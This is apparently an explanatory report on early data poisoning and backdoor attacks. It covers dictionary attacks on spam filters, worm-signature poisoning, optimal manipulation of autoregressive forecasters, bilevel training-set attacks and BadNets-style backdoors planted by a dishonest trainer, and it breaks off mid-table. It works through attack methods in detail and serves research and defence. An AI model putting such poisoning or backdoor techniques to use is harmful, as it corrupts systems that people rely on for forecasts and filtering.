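# Early data poisoning and backdoor attacks on machine learning: autoregressive forecasters, BadNets and the model supply chain

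## Background: where an attacker can interfere with a learned model

In a data poisoning attack, someone alters or adds training data so that the model learned from it behaves as the attacker wants. A backdoor, also called a trojan, is hidden behaviour in a model that appears only when the input contains a particular feature, called the trigger. Both belong to adversarial machine learning, the study of how learning systems fail when people try to make them fail. The earliest practical work, around 2004, dealt with spam filters. Two later papers widened the subject considerably. Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2016), in *Data Poisoning Attacks against Autoregressive Models*, worked out how to steer a price forecast by altering the numbers fed into the forecasting model. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, showed that whoever trains an image classifier for someone else can put a backdoor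 in it. Neither attack requires breaking into the machine that runs the model.

### How a model is fitted, checked and used

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an email, and returns a category, such as spam. Nobody writes the function by hand. A developer collects examples, attaches the right answer to each (its label), and has an algorithm search for the function that makes the smallest errors on them. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, give the standard formulation:

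$$f^* = \arg\min_{f \in F} \sum_{(x_i, y_i) \in S} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Here $S$ is the training set, $x_i$ an example, $y_i$ its label, and $F$ the family of functions that the algorithm may choose from. The loss $\ell$ is zero when the answer is right and positive when it is wrong. Choosing $f$ usually means choosing a set of numbers called weights. A simple spam filter has one weight per word, while a neural network passes the input through many layers of weighted sums and can have millions of weights. After training, anyone can run the model with only the weights and the layout of the layers.

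A low loss on the training set doesn't show that a model will work on new inputs, because a lookup table of the training examples would score perfectly and fail on everything else. Developers therefore hold back some labelled examples. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, Lowd and Meek had 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had volunteered to label. They trained their filters on 490,000 and used the other 10,000, the validation set, to choose settings. For the final test, they used 10,000 messages that different users had received the following week. All such checks assume what statisticians call stationarity, that future inputs will resemble those already collected, which an adversary has an incentive to violate.

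In 2017, training a large network from scratch often took weeks on many processors, as Gu and colleagues noted, so many users paid a cloud service to do it or downloaded a trained model and adapted it. Adapting a model this way, called fine-tuning, means training some or all of its weights further on new data. It could take a few hours on a single graphics processor.

An outsider can interfere with this process at four places: the training data, the training process, the finished weights and the inputs. The data is probably the most exposed, since much of it comes from strangers. Hotmail's labels came from volunteers, and Lowd and Meek allowed that some of them might mislabel messages maliciously. Language models learn from web pages that anyone can write, and according to *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* (2020), in many settings nobody inspects the training text by hand.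 Whoever operates the training computers can change the code, the settings and the choice of examples. Anyone who handles the weights file on its way to the user can edit or swap it. Once the model is in use, its inputs come from the public. Large language models have more openings because developers train them in stages, first pre-training them on bulk text, then fine-tuning them, then adjusting them to human preferences. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, count each stage as a possible point of attack.

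### One spam filter, three attacks

Suppose a company filters its staff's email with SpamBayes, a free program that learns from past messages, and retrains it every week on whatever has come in. For each word $w$ the program computes a spam score from simple counts:

$$\text{score}(w) = \frac{a_w}{a_w + b_w}$$

Here $a_w$ is the share of spam in the training set that contains the word $w$, and $b_w$ is the share of legitimate mail in the training set that does. SpamBayes smooths the word scores, then combines those of the most informative words in a message to classify it as spam, legitimate or unsure.

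An attacker can poison this filter by sending it mail to learn from. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues did this with messages that each contained an entire English dictionary of 98,568 words. The company correctly labels these messages as spam, so the filter learns to associate every ordinary word in them with spam. The effect is large for uncommon words. With 5,000 training messages of each kind, a word that occurs in ten legitimate messages and one spam message has a raw score of 0.09. Adding 101 dictionary messages raises that score to 0.91. In the experiments, 101 messages, a poisoning rate of 1% (the fraction of the training data that the attacker supplied), pushed so much legitimate mail out of the inbox that most users would have had no reason to keep the filter. As Nelson and colleagues pointed out, the 1% figure makes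 the attack look somewhat smaller than it was, because dictionary messages are so long that at a rate of 2% they held six to seven times as many words as all the genuine mail together.

A deployment-time attack alters the inputs to a trained model without changing the model. A spammer, for example, can pad an advertisement with words that the filter associates with legitimate mail. Lowd and Meek measured how much padding was needed to get past two common types of filter. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spammers had already been adding them for some time. Words common in ordinary English text but rare in spam worked much better. With a well-chosen source of text, adding fewer than 150 of them got half of the blocked spam through. If the attacker could send test messages and see which ones the filter stopped, 30 words were enough. Lowd and Meek tentatively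 proposed retraining the filter often. That helps against padding, but each retraining also gives an attacker another chance to carry out the dictionary attack.

A spam filter with a backdoor works normally except when a message contains a secret phrase, such as three words that never otherwise occur together. An attacker could create the backdoor by adding messages with the phrase to the training set, labelled as legitimate. Nelson and colleagues deliberately ruled this out by assuming that all attack mail is labelled as spam, but they noted that attack mail labelled as legitimate could enable stronger attacks that put spam in the inbox. A dishonest contractor who trains the filter for the company could create the backdoor more easily, by writing the exception directly into the weights. A careful reader might notice the odd entry in a filter with one weight per word, but this would be harder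 in a neural network, where the weights have no such labels.

Poisoning and backdoors overlap because poisoning is a method of attack and a backdoor is one possible result. A backdoor differs from the padding trick, although both get a doctored message into the inbox. Padding exploits weaknesses that an honestly trained filter already has, and the spammer must find them. With a backdoor, the attacker chooses the trigger in advance and builds a matching weakness into the filter.

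### Spam filters and worm detectors before 2016

The earliest work was theoretical, including a 1993 proof by Michael Kearns and Ming Li of a limit on learning from maliciously corrupted examples. As Barreno and colleagues summarise it, a learner can in general keep its error rate below $\varepsilon$ only if the adversary controls less than $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$ of the training data, or about 9% for an error rate of 10%.

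Barreno and colleagues supplied the vocabulary for these attacks by sorting them along three axes, using as their running example an intrusion detector, a program that watches network traffic for break-ins. An attack is *causative* if it influences the training data, and *exploratory* if it leaves training alone and probes the finished model for information or blind spots. It violates *integrity* if it gets something harmful accepted, or *availability* if it causes so many errors that people switch the system off. It can be *targeted* at a few inputs or *indiscriminate*. The dictionary attack is causative, indiscriminate and aimed at availability. Nelson and colleagues also tried a targeted version, in which a contractor stops a customer from seeing rival bids by sending the customer spam full of the rivals' names and products. With 300 such messages added to an inbox of 5,000, an attacker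 who guessed 30% of the words in the target email could change the filter's verdict on 60% of the targets.

Barreno and colleagues also asked how much work a causative attack takes, using a toy detector that they could analyse exactly. The detector accepts any data point within a fixed radius of the average of past data, and it retrains on the points it accepts. An attacker can drag the centre towards a chosen intrusion by repeatedly placing points just inside the edge. Starting from $N$ honest points, moving the centre by $D$ radii takes at least $N(e^D - 1)$ attack points. With 1,000 honest points, that is about 1,700 for one radius, 6,400 for two and 19,000 for three. The number climbs this quickly because the attacker's earlier points stay in the average, so each new point moves it less. The result is reassuring, since it holds even for a powerful attacker who supplies all the new data,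 but the detector is unrealistically simple.

Newsome, Karp and Song, in *Paragraph*, attacked something closer to a real system in the same year. Polygraph was a program that studied captured copies of an internet worm (malicious code that spreads by itself) and produced a signature, a set of byte strings by which firewalls could recognise further copies. One of its algorithms kept every string that occurred in all of the captured copies. So the attacker invents $k$ meaningless strings and puts each one into each copy of the worm with probability $p$. After $s$ captures, about $kp^s$ of the strings have turned up every time by luck, and Polygraph includes them in the signature. A fresh copy escapes unless it happens to carry all of them, which gives an expected escape rate of

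$$1 - p^{\,kp^s}$$

If each copy of a worm includes each of 400 useless strings with probability 0.995, a signature learned from 100 captured copies contains about 242 of those strings and misses about 70% of new copies. Newsome and colleagues estimate that attacks of this type let a worm infect 33% of vulnerable machines, when Polygraph could otherwise have stopped it at 0.5%.

Every sample was a genuine worm and was correctly labelled. Checking the labels, the obvious defence against poisoning, would therefore have found nothing wrong. Researchers later revived the idea of poisoning with correctly labelled samples for image classifiers, under the name clean-label attack.

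"Poisoning" became the usual word for the causative attacks in this taxonomy. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (2012) used it that way for attacks on a widely used type of classifier. Attempts outside the laboratory were cruder. *Concealed Data Poisoning Attacks on NLP Models* cites two, against Gmail's spam filter and against Tay, a Microsoft chatbot.

### Two meanings of "autoregressive"

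The title of the 2016 paper can mislead readers, because most people now meet the word "autoregressive" in descriptions of language models. In both forecasting and language modeling, the word means that a model predicts the next item of a sequence from the items before it, then uses that prediction to predict the following item.

In statistics, the classic autoregressive model is a linear formula for a series of numbers:

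$$x_t = c + \theta_1 x_{t-1} + \theta_2 x_{t-2} + \dots + \theta_d x_{t-d}$$

A linear autoregressive forecaster predicts tomorrow's value as a weighted sum of the last $d$ values plus a constant. Alfeld and colleagues (2016) used five past values in their experiment on natural gas prices, so the whole model fits on one line. Language models are also called autoregressive, but they work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A neural network assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the text so far, and the program picks one, appends it and repeats. Such a network has billions of weights and is nonlinear overall. The 2016 paper covers only linear forecasters, and its central calculation depends on their linearity, so its results do not automatically apply to language models.

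### What the 2016 and 2017 papers added

Earlier analyses of intelligent adversaries had concentrated on classification and regression, where examples are usually assumed to be independent. Values in a time series depend on one another, and a forecaster that reuses its own predictions carries one false value into every later forecast. Alfeld and colleagues framed the attack on such a forecaster as an optimisation problem. The attacker specifies a target forecast and the limits on her changes, then calculates the best change within those limits. The paper's title calls this "data poisoning", but the forecaster's coefficients are fixed and known, and the attacker alters only the recent values fed into it. This report therefore classes it as a deployment-time attack. It also fits awkwardly into the 2006 taxonomy, where attacks on a finished model mostly consist of probing it.

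BadNets changed the threat model, which states what an attacker wants, knows and can change, and what the defender can check. Earlier work on poisoning had typically let the attacker control a fixed share of the training data but not the training algorithm. Gu and colleagues made the trainer the attacker, who could add examples, change settings or write the weights by hand, as long as the model had the architecture the user ordered and met the user's accuracy target on held-out data. The attacker's goal also changed. Most earlier poisoning attacks had tried to ruin a classifier's accuracy, as Miller, Xiang and Kesidis (2019) observed in *Adversarial Learning in Statistical Classification*, and that kind of damage tends to be noticeable. Gu and colleagues compare their attack with one by Shen and colleagues on a model trained jointly by many users, in which poisoning 10% of the data made the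 model misclassify a chosen category 99% of the time. Any validation set would have revealed that error, but a backdoored model can score as well as a clean one because the user's validation set contains no triggers.

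## Steering a fixed forecaster by altering the values it reads

In the attack that Alfeld and colleagues described in 2016, Bob forecasts a series of numbers, such as daily gas prices, from its most recent values. Alice falsifies some of those values before they reach him, to bring his forecast close to one that suits her. She may, for example, be about to trade with him in a futures market, where two parties agree today on a price for a later date. Each of them gains from a good forecast and also from the other's bad one.

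Bob's formula is fixed and Alice knows it, so this is a deployment-time attack despite the paper's title. Alfeld, Vartanian and colleagues (2019), in *Attacking Data Transforming Learners at Training Time*, described it the same way and contrasted it with their own attack, which corrupts the history from which Bob learns his formula. The 2016 title uses "data poisoning" broadly. Alfeld, Zhu and Barford (2017), in *Explicit Defense Actions Against Test-Set Attacks*, counted changes to a finished model's inputs as one of two forms of data poisoning.

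### Moving Friday's forecast

Alfeld and colleagues explain the attack with a model of order 2, which means that it uses two past values. Bob multiplies the latest value by 0.5 and subtracts 0.6 times the value before it. On Tuesday evening he has a value of 1 for Monday and 2 for Tuesday, and he forecasts the next three days:

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{Wednesday} &= 0.5 \times 2 - 0.6 \times 1 = 0.4 \\
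\text{Thursday} &= 0.5 \times 0.4 - 0.6 \times 2 = -1 \\
\text{Friday} &= 0.5 \times (-1) - 0.6 \times 0.4 = -0.74
\end{aligned}
$$

Bob forecasts Wednesday from recorded values alone. For Thursday, he treats his Wednesday forecast as a recorded value, and for Friday he uses only earlier forecasts. This method, called recursive forecasting, lets him use a one-step formula to forecast any number of days ahead.

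Alice needs Bob's weights, and she can work them out from his forecasts. Suppose she sees all three forecasts, knows that Tuesday's value was 2 and knows that the model has order 2. If she calls the weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, Bob's calculations for Thursday and Friday must have been:

$$
\begin{aligned}
0.4\,\theta_1 + 2\,\theta_2 &= -1 \\
-1\,\theta_1 + 0.4\,\theta_2 &= -0.74
\end{aligned}
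$$

The only solution is $\theta_1 = 0.5$ and $\theta_2 = -0.6$. Putting these into the calculation for Wednesday also gives her Monday's value. If Bob also published a forecast for Saturday, she wouldn't need Tuesday's value either. Real forecasts are usually rounded, so her answer would be approximate, and she would need one more equation if the model had a constant term.

With the weights in hand, Alice can write Friday's forecast directly in terms of the values she can falsify:

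$$\text{Friday} = 0.21 \times \text{Monday} - 0.475 \times \text{Tuesday}$$

To raise Friday's forecast, she should therefore raise Monday's value and lower Tuesday's. If she can change each by at most 0.5, she reports 1.5 for both days. Bob's forecasts become −0.15, −0.975 and −0.3975, which raises Friday's by about 0.34. Most of the rise comes from changing Tuesday's value, which affects Friday's forecast only through the forecasts for Wednesday and Thursday. An attacker who guessed that high inputs produce high forecasts might raise both days by 0.5, which would lower Friday's forecast to −0.8725.

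As a side effect, the attack also lowers Wednesday's forecast from 0.4 to −0.15. If Alice cares about Wednesday as well as Friday, she has to trade one off against the other, and with more inputs and days she can no longer do this by eye.

### The attack as a quadratic program

For the general case, let Bob's model have order $d$ and let him forecast $h$ steps ahead, a number called the horizon. Alfeld and colleagues put the latest values in a column $x$ of length $h$, with zeros at the top if there are too few of them. They then define a one-step matrix $S$. Multiplying the column by $S$ drops its top entry, moves the others up one place and puts the next forecast at the bottom. In the example:

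$$
S = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 0 & -0.6 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad
x = \begin{bmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \\ 2 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad
Sx = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \\ 0.4 \end{bmatrix}
$$

After $h$ multiplications the recorded values have all dropped out, and the column $S^h x$ holds Bob's $h$ forecasts. Alice's changes form a shorter column $\delta$ with $d$ entries. A padding matrix $Z$ adds zeros at the top so that she can add her changes to $x$, and Bob's forecast becomes $S^h(x + Z\delta)$. Her problem is then:

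$$
\min_{\delta} \;\; \text{loss}\big(S^h(x + Z\delta) - t\big) + \text{effort}(\delta)
\qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \text{size}(\delta) \le \beta
$$

The target $t$ is the forecast she wants Bob to make. The loss measures how far his actual forecast is from $t$, the effort is a penalty on her changes, and the budget $\beta$ is a hard limit on them.

Every step of Bob's calculation is linear, so Alice's changes shift his forecast by $S^h Z \delta$ whatever the true values are. In the example, this matrix is:

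$$
S^3 Z = \begin{bmatrix} -0.6 & 0.5 \\ -0.3 & -0.35 \\ 0.21 & -0.475 \end{bmatrix}
$$

Its left column shows how much adding 1 to Monday's value changes each of the three forecasts, and its right column shows the same for Tuesday's. The bottom row contains the two numbers from the formula for Friday.

The problem becomes easy to solve if the loss is a weighted sum of squared misses. Let $W$ be a matrix holding the weights, with large entries for the days Alice cares about most. Leaving out effort for now, expanding the square and dropping the terms she cannot influence gives:

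$$
\min_{\delta} \;\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top Q\,\delta + c^\top \delta, \qquad
Q = (S^h Z)^\top W\, S^h Z, \qquad
c = (S^h Z)^\top W\,(S^h x - t)
$$

This quadratic function is convex, so any local minimum is also a global minimum. If Alice's limits are linear inequalities, the problem is a convex quadratic program, which free software solves routinely. She can therefore find the best attack within those limits and know that it is the best.

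### What Alice can afford

Alfeld and colleagues describe three kinds of limit, each with an example. In one, Bob forecasts visits to a website to place advertisements, and Alice controls a botnet (a group of hijacked computers). She can add up to $\beta$ fake visits a day but cannot remove real ones, so each change lies between 0 and $\beta$, which is a per-step budget. In another, Alice trades gas and can use her stored gas to inflate past values but not to deflate them. Her changes must be positive and add up to at most $\beta$, which is a total budget.

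These limits make a large difference even in the three-day example. The table gives Alice's best attempt at raising Friday's forecast under different limits.

| Alice's limit | Monday | Tuesday | Friday's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1 | 2 | −0.74 |
| 0.5 a day, up or down | 1.5 | 1.5 | −0.3975 |
| 0.5 a day, up only | 1.5 | 2 | −0.635 |
| Total of 1, up only | 2 | 2 | −0.53 |

If the attacker cannot lower Tuesday's value, she loses the more effective of her two changes, and doubling the amount she may add to Monday's value only partly makes up for the loss.

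The third story has no hard limit. Alice runs a paper mill, and Bob forecasts electricity use. She can raise her consumption by turning on heaters or lower it by cutting production, and she pays for both. Alfeld and colleagues approximate her cost by a quadratic term $\lambda\,\delta^\top H \delta$, where $H$ describes how costly each day's change is and $\lambda$ how much she minds paying. The best attack then has an explicit formula:

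$$\delta = -(Q + 2\lambda H)^{-1} c$$

If changes to Monday's and Tuesday's values take equal effort and the attacker cares only about Friday's forecast, she should change Tuesday's value about 2.3 times as much as Monday's, in the opposite direction, because Tuesday's value affects that forecast about 2.3 times as strongly and with the opposite sign.

Alice cannot reach some targets, however much she changes the values. Suppose she wants Bob to forecast 1, 10 and 10 for Wednesday, Thursday and Friday. If his first two forecasts are 1 and 10, his formula gives $0.5 \times 10 - 0.6 \times 1 = 4.4$ for Friday. She controls only two numbers, so she cannot set three forecasts independently. If all three days matter equally to her, the closest reachable forecast is about −1.1, 11.7 and 6.5. Even that may require changes too large to be practical, since she would have to report about −15.2 for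 Monday and −20.5 for Tuesday. Alfeld and colleagues call the distance from her target to the closest reachable forecast her "disappointment". It separates failures due to Bob's model from failures due to the limit on how much she can change the values.

### Tests on random models and on gas prices

Alfeld and colleagues compared the exact solution with two simpler attackers to find out whether it was worth computing. The random attacker tried 100 sets of changes and kept the best. The greedy attacker chose the best change to the latest value alone, then the best change to the value before it, and so on, without revising earlier choices.

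Alfeld and colleagues began with four randomly drawn models of order 5, a horizon of seven steps and 1,000 random targets for each model. Alice could raise or lower each value by up to 1/3, and the random noise in the series had a standard deviation of 1. The optimal attack always did best, as it must by definition, but its margin varied from model to model, and they thought it unclear whether the gain was significant. They then attacked 1,000 different randomly drawn models once each, and set aside the worst 5% of results because the losses had a long tail. Both simple attackers did much worse than the optimal one, and the greedy attacker did only slightly better than the random one.

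The other test used US natural gas prices for 2014. Alfeld and colleagues subtracted the average from the prices, fitted a model of order 5 and forecast ten days ahead. An attacker they call Alice High wanted peaks of 0.15 on the fifth and tenth days and zero on the other eight. Alice Low wanted equal dips on the same days. Both gave the other eight days a tenth of the weight and had a total budget of 0.1, less than the height of a single peak.

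Alice High produced both peaks and came very close to the best forecast any attack on this model could reach. Alice Low produced the second dip but missed the first. The closest reachable forecast to her target contained the first dip, but her constraints ruled out the attack needed to reach it. Both attackers could only raise past values, which may have hurt Alice Low more, although Bob's original forecast also gave them different starting points.

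A budget of 0.1 could therefore change a real forecast considerably. The experiment is less convincing as an illustration of market manipulation. In the accompanying story, Alice falsifies quantities such as the fuel in storage or the apparent demand, but in the calculation she alters the settlement prices themselves, which Bob could look up. Alfeld and colleagues also did not test whether Bob would notice the changes or whether Alice would make money.

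They did examine what happens as her budget shrinks, again using the gas prices but with a per-step limit, no rule against lowering values and 1,000 targets. Under loose limits the greedy attack was already fairly close to the optimal one, and the gap closed as the limits tightened. The random attack also caught up. So if Bob can hold attackers to small changes, through inspection or the threat of punishment, the best attack does less harm and has less of an advantage over a crude one.

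### Acting before all the values are known

Alfeld and colleagues assume that Alice sees every value in Bob's window before she changes any of them. This assumption fits a company that falsifies its accounts at the end of the year, but not the paper mill, which has to use or save Monday's electricity on Monday. Alfeld and colleagues left the case of an attacker who must act day by day for future work. They pointed out that she can never do better than one who sees every value first, so their optimal attack is an upper limit on what she can achieve.

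Whether the attacker benefits from knowing future values depends on her aim. If she only wants Friday's forecast to be as high as possible, she doesn't need to know them. Adding 0.5 to Monday's value and subtracting 0.5 from Tuesday's raises the forecast by the same amount whatever the true values are, so she can change Monday's value before she knows Tuesday's. Knowing future values helps if she wants the forecast to be a particular number, because the right change then depends on what Bob would have forecast without her interference.

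Chen and Zhu (2020), in *Optimal Attack against Autoregressive Models by Manipulating the Environment*, dropped the 2016 assumption that a false value for Monday leaves Tuesday's true value unchanged. Their attacker changes the world that Bob observes, and the world then develops from its altered state. Someone who buys up gas on Monday, for example, will probably affect Tuesday's price as well. The paper treats the attack as a problem in optimal control, the branch of engineering concerned with steering a system over time at the least cost. The attacker's total cost combines how far Bob's forecasts fall from her target path with what she spends on interference.

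If the environment and Bob's model are both linear and the costs are quadratic, a standard method called the linear quadratic regulator solves the problem. It first finds the best action for every situation that might arise on the last day. It then does the same for the day before, assuming the attacker will act optimally on the last day, and continues back to the first day. The resulting rule gives each day's action from the values seen so far, so the attacker doesn't need to know future values.

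An attacker who looks only one day ahead can do much worse than one who plans further ahead, as Bob's model from the three-day example shows. Suppose Alice can set each day's value, Monday's value is 1, and she wants his next-day forecast to equal 1 every day. On Tuesday she must set the value to 3.2, because $0.5 \times 3.2 - 0.6 \times 1 = 1$. On Wednesday she needs 5.84 to cancel the effect of Tuesday's 3.2, on Thursday about 9, and twenty days after the start about 412. Every forecast equals 1, but her interference grows without limit. A patient attacker would set Tuesday's value to −10 and accept one bad forecast of −5.6. If she then holds the value at −10, Bob forecasts $0.5 \times (-10) - 0.6 \times (-10) = 1$ from then on. The short-sighted attacker never finds this solution because the first forecast misses the target.

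Chen and Zhu also considered nonlinear models and attackers with less knowledge. For nonlinear models they used model predictive control, in which the attacker plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step, and plans again after seeing the result. An attacker who does not know the models can first estimate them from observations, a procedure called system identification. Errors in her estimates make her plan less effective, so a forecaster gets some protection from keeping his model private. That protection is likely to be small if he publishes forecasts from a linear model, because Alice easily recovered the weights of one above.

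A related difficulty appears when Alice attacks a forecast that Bob updates every day. Each recorded value stays in Bob's window for several days and contributes to several forecasts, and Alice cannot change it once Bob has seen it. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) discusses this difficulty and reports that earlier attacks on neural forecasters calculated the changes for each window separately, and so assigned different false values to the same moment.

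The three-day example has the same problem. On Tuesday evening Alice lowers Tuesday's value to 1.5 to raise the forecast three days ahead. On Wednesday evening Tuesday's value is the older of Bob's two inputs, so to raise the new three-day forecast she would need it to be 2.5 instead. The 2016 attack avoids this contradiction only because it deals with a single forecast. Chen and Zhu's attacker avoids it in general, because she acts on the environment once a day and the effects of her earlier actions carry over into later forecasts.

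Su and colleagues combined the changes needed in every window containing a given moment into a single change for that moment. In tests on three datasets and four current forecasting models, their changes did more damage than those from earlier methods that were also limited to one change per moment. Having to keep the changes consistent makes the attack harder but does not protect the forecaster.

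### Forecasters that are not linear

The quadratic program requires Bob's model to be linear, and in 2016 Alfeld and colleagues named nonlinear models as future work. Later researchers mostly borrowed methods from attacks on image classifiers. In one such method, projected gradient descent, the attacker calculates how the forecast responds to a tiny change in each input, moves all the inputs a small step in the direction that helps her, cuts back any change that exceeds the limit, and repeats. This works on any model whose responses she can calculate, but unlike the quadratic program, it does not guarantee that she has found the best attack.

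In *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this attack to six large neural networks, including TimesFM and Chronos. Developers trained these models on many kinds of data, and users can apply them to a new series without further training. The attacks left the models' weights unchanged, as in the 2016 setting. Zhang and colleagues built each target forecast by stretching or flipping the model's own forecast, adding a steady drift to it, or shifting a few selected steps. They limited both the share of past values the attacker could alter and the size of each change.

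Small changes steered the forecasts towards these targets, across data from fields such as energy, weather and healthcare. The values closest to the forecast tended to be the most vulnerable. Zhang and colleagues also tested attacks in which the attacker could only submit inputs and read the resulting forecasts, and had to estimate the model's responses by trial. Some design features, including training on several tasks at once, may make a model more robust, but all six models had weaknesses. The vulnerability Alfeld and colleagues described evidently extends beyond a formula with five weights, although the best attack can be calculated exactly only for such a formula.

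### Verifying one day's value

In 2017, Alfeld and colleagues asked which day's value Bob should check if he can verify one input independently, for instance by getting a price from another source. They assumed that Alice cannot falsify the value he checks.

They modelled this as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a move and the other responds to it. Bob announces the day he will verify. Alice sees his choice, his model and the true values, then alters the values for the remaining days within her limits. Bob knows those limits but not her target or how she measures success. His loss is the squared distance between his forecast and the one he would have made from unaltered data.

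Since Bob doesn't know what Alice wants, he prepares for the attack that would move his forecast furthest in any direction. Alfeld and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to guarding against the worst possible attacker, because one possible Alice has exactly that furthest forecast as her target, and no other Alice can do more harm.

For a linear model, the largest shift does not depend on the true values, so Bob can calculate it in advance. The difficulty depends on the form of Alice's limits. If each day has its own limit, no efficient method is known for the general problem. With five inputs, though, Bob can try all 32 combinations, because the worst attack pushes every value to one of its two extremes. Alfeld and colleagues instead limited the sum of the squared changes. With that limit, a standard matrix calculation, the singular value decomposition, gives the exact answer for models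 of any order.

One example is a stock forecast with weights 1.5 and −1, which Bob uses to predict Friday and Saturday from Wednesday and Thursday. The squares of Alice's changes can total at most 1. If Bob verifies Wednesday, she adds 1 to Thursday, which shifts his forecasts by 1.5 and 1.25 and gives him a loss of $1.5^2 + 1.25^2 \approx 3.8$. If he verifies Thursday, she adds 1 to Wednesday and his loss is $1^2 + 1.5^2 = 3.25$, so he does better to verify Thursday. If he verified neither, she could raise one day and lower the other for a loss of about 6.9. Much of the benefit of checking either day comes from preventing her from changing both together.

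Alfeld and colleagues then fitted models of order 5 to ten futures markets, including gold, silver, natural gas and the Russian rouble, using about a month of prices for each. Verifying the single best day cut Bob's worst-case loss by between 78% (the rouble) and just over 97% (silver), compared with verifying nothing. The loss is a squared error, so the distance Alice can move the forecast fell by less, roughly 53% for the rouble and 83% for silver.

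In all ten markets, the best day to verify was the most recent one, which also had the largest weight in the model. Neither property reliably identifies the best day in other models, so Bob has to calculate it for his own. In 10,000 randomly generated models, Alfeld and colleagues found that the day with the largest weight was the best choice only about 55% of the time, and the most recent day about 49%. In roughly 24% of the models, neither was best. In the three-day example from 2016, Monday has a larger weight than Tuesday (0.6 against 0.5), but verifying Monday leaves Bob with a worst-case loss of about 0.60, while verifying Tuesday leaves 0.49.

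For the defence to work, Bob needs to check the chosen value before he makes his forecast, using a source that Alice cannot influence. This is easy for a price published by an exchange, but harder for a rival's fuel stocks or a company's latest sales, where the newest figure may be the last that anyone else can confirm. Bob also needs to know which days Alice can alter more easily than others. He doesn't need to know the overall size of her limits, because doubling all her changes quadruples his loss whichever day he verifies, so the ranking of the days stays the same. He must also be able to trust his own weights, since verifying Tuesday's price will not help him if Alice corrupted the history from which he estimated them. The percentages describe only the worst possible attacker. If Alice never intended to alter the day that Bob verifies, his check does not reduce the damage she does.

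## Corrupting the history from which a forecaster is trained

Bob usually estimates his weights from past data. An attacker who alters that history affects every forecast he makes afterwards, even when his recent values are accurate. In 2019, Alfeld and colleagues illustrated this with the sale of a company. Alice is the seller, and Bob fits an autoregressive model to her past quarterly profits to estimate future ones. She can reschedule sales or large purchases, possibly legally, to move profits between quarters until they appear to be recovering.

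This is data poisoning in the strict sense, and the best attack is harder to calculate than in 2016, when the weights were fixed. Alice now has to work out which weights Bob will choose after she has changed the data, so her optimisation problem contains his:

$$
\min_{\delta \in C} \; \ell_A(\theta^*) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta} \; \ell_B(v + \delta;\, \theta)
$$

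Here $v$ is the true history, $\delta$ is Alice's changes to it and $C$ is the set of changes she can make. Bob picks the weights $\theta^*$ that minimise his fitting error $\ell_B$ on the altered history. Alice's loss $\ell_A$ measures how far those weights are from the ones she wants. Mathematicians call this a bilevel problem. Mei and Zhu (2015), in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*, point out that such problems are NP-hard in general, which means that no known efficient method solves all of them. Trial and error is also slow, because Alice would have to refit Bob's model for every set of changes she tried.

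### Predicting how the victim's model will respond

Alice can avoid most of this refitting because she knows something about where Bob's search ends. At his best fit, the slope of the fitting error with respect to the weights is zero. Call this slope $g(v, \theta)$. If she changes the data slightly, the weights have to move just enough to bring the slope back to zero:

$$
\frac{\partial g}{\partial \theta}\, d\theta + \frac{\partial g}{\partial v}\, dv = 0
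\qquad \Longrightarrow \qquad
\frac{d\theta}{dv} = -\left(\frac{\partial g}{\partial \theta}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial g}{\partial v}
$$

The formula on the right, which follows from the implicit function theorem, shows how each weight responds to a small change in each data value. Alice can use it to improve her attack iteratively, refitting the model only once per step.

Battista Biggio, Blaine Nelson and Pavel Laskov used this idea in their 2012 paper *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*. A support vector machine separates two categories with a boundary whose position depends only on the training points close to it or on the wrong side of it. The attacker adds one point with a fixed label, then repeatedly moves it in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss on a validation set the attacker has collected. The formula for how the classifier responds to each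 move holds only while the same training points determine the boundary, so the attacker takes small steps and updates the classifier after each one.

Biggio and colleagues tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, such as 7 and 1, with 100 training images per classifier. In the runs they show, adding a single image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. The attacker started with a mislabelled copy of a real image, which did much less harm before it was adjusted. The adjustments made a 7 labelled as a 1 look more like a 1. The training sets were very small, which helps an attacker who adds only one image. The attacker also knew all the training data, which the researchers acknowledged is generally unrealistic, but they suggested that an attacker could use similar data instead.

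Mei and Zhu extended the method to a broad family of learners. It works if the fitting problem is convex and the attacker changes continuous quantities rather than discrete ones such as labels. They also added a penalty for the attacker's effort. In one test, the attacker wanted a spam filter to ignore the word "credit". Deleting the word from every training email achieves this, but the optimised attack took about 40% less effort. It lowered the word's frequency in spam and raised it in legitimate mail.

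Their clearest example uses the number of days on which Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year from 1900 to 2000. A straight line fitted to these 101 values falls by about 0.1 days a year, and the attacker wants to hide this warming trend by making the line completely flat with the least effort. If effort is the sum of the squared changes, the best attack tilts the whole series. For a slope of exactly −0.1, the attacker subtracts five days from the first year and adds five to the last, with smaller changes in between. If effort is the sum of the absolute changes, the best attack alters only the last year, but has to add about 172 frozen days to it.

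Mei and Zhu suggested that analysts could defend a dataset by inspecting the values an optimal attack would most likely change. Anyone looking at the data would notice an extra 172 days of ice in one winter, but changes of five days or less would be much harder to spot. The defence therefore depends on guessing how the attacker measures effort.

### One value in several rows

To fit an autoregressive model with ordinary regression software, Bob first turns the series into a table of examples. Each row contains a value to be predicted, the target, and the values that came before it, the features. Alfeld and colleagues illustrate this with a series of six values, *a* to *f*, and a model of order 2:

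| Target | One step earlier | Two steps earlier |
|---|---|---|
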